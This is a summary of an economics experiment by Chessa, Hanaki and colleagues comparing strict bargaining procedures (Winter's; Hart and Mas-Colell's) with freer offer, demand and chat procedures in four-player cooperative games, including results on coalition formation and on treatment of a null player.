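In *An experimental Nash program*, Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) tested whether strict bargaining procedures make full cooperation more likely. They recruited 344 students in Osaka and compared them with 176 from an earlier experiment. Students played four games twice each in groups of four, with new groups and roles in every round. The all-player coalition was worth 100 points in two games and 200 in the other two.

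The earlier subjects had used one of two strict procedures. In Eyal Winter's procedure, players take turns stating how much they require to join a coalition. In Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's, a proposer offers a division, and if anyone rejects it, the proposer leaves with only what he or she could earn alone. In theory, both procedures always produce the all-player coalition, and average payoffs equal the Shapley value. The new subjects could make and revise offers or demands in any order for five to six minutes, and some could also chat.

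The all-player coalition formed more often overall under the freer procedures, although the difference was not significant in every comparison. Chat made it significantly more common in two of the games when players bargained through offers, and also led to more equal divisions. Whether players made offers or demands had no significant effect on how often this coalition formed.

Chessa and colleagues suggest that the strict procedures failed partly because they favour whoever moves first. In a three-player example with 100 to share, Winter's procedure in theory gives players 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of 40, 40 and 20 if they move in that order, although players 2 and 3 have identical positions in the game. Under the freer procedures, players could keep adjusting an unequal proposal. In one group, all four offers were for the all-player coalition, and everyone approved the last one, an equal split.

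One game included a null player, who added nothing to any coalition. Under the freer procedures, the most common result was a coalition of the other three players. If they expected the Shapley value, they had no reason to exclude the null player, who would have received nothing. But if they expected an equal split, including the null player would have reduced each of their shares from 33.3 points to 25. Their choice of partners therefore fits equal sharing better than the Shapley value, which the strict procedures are supposed to produce.
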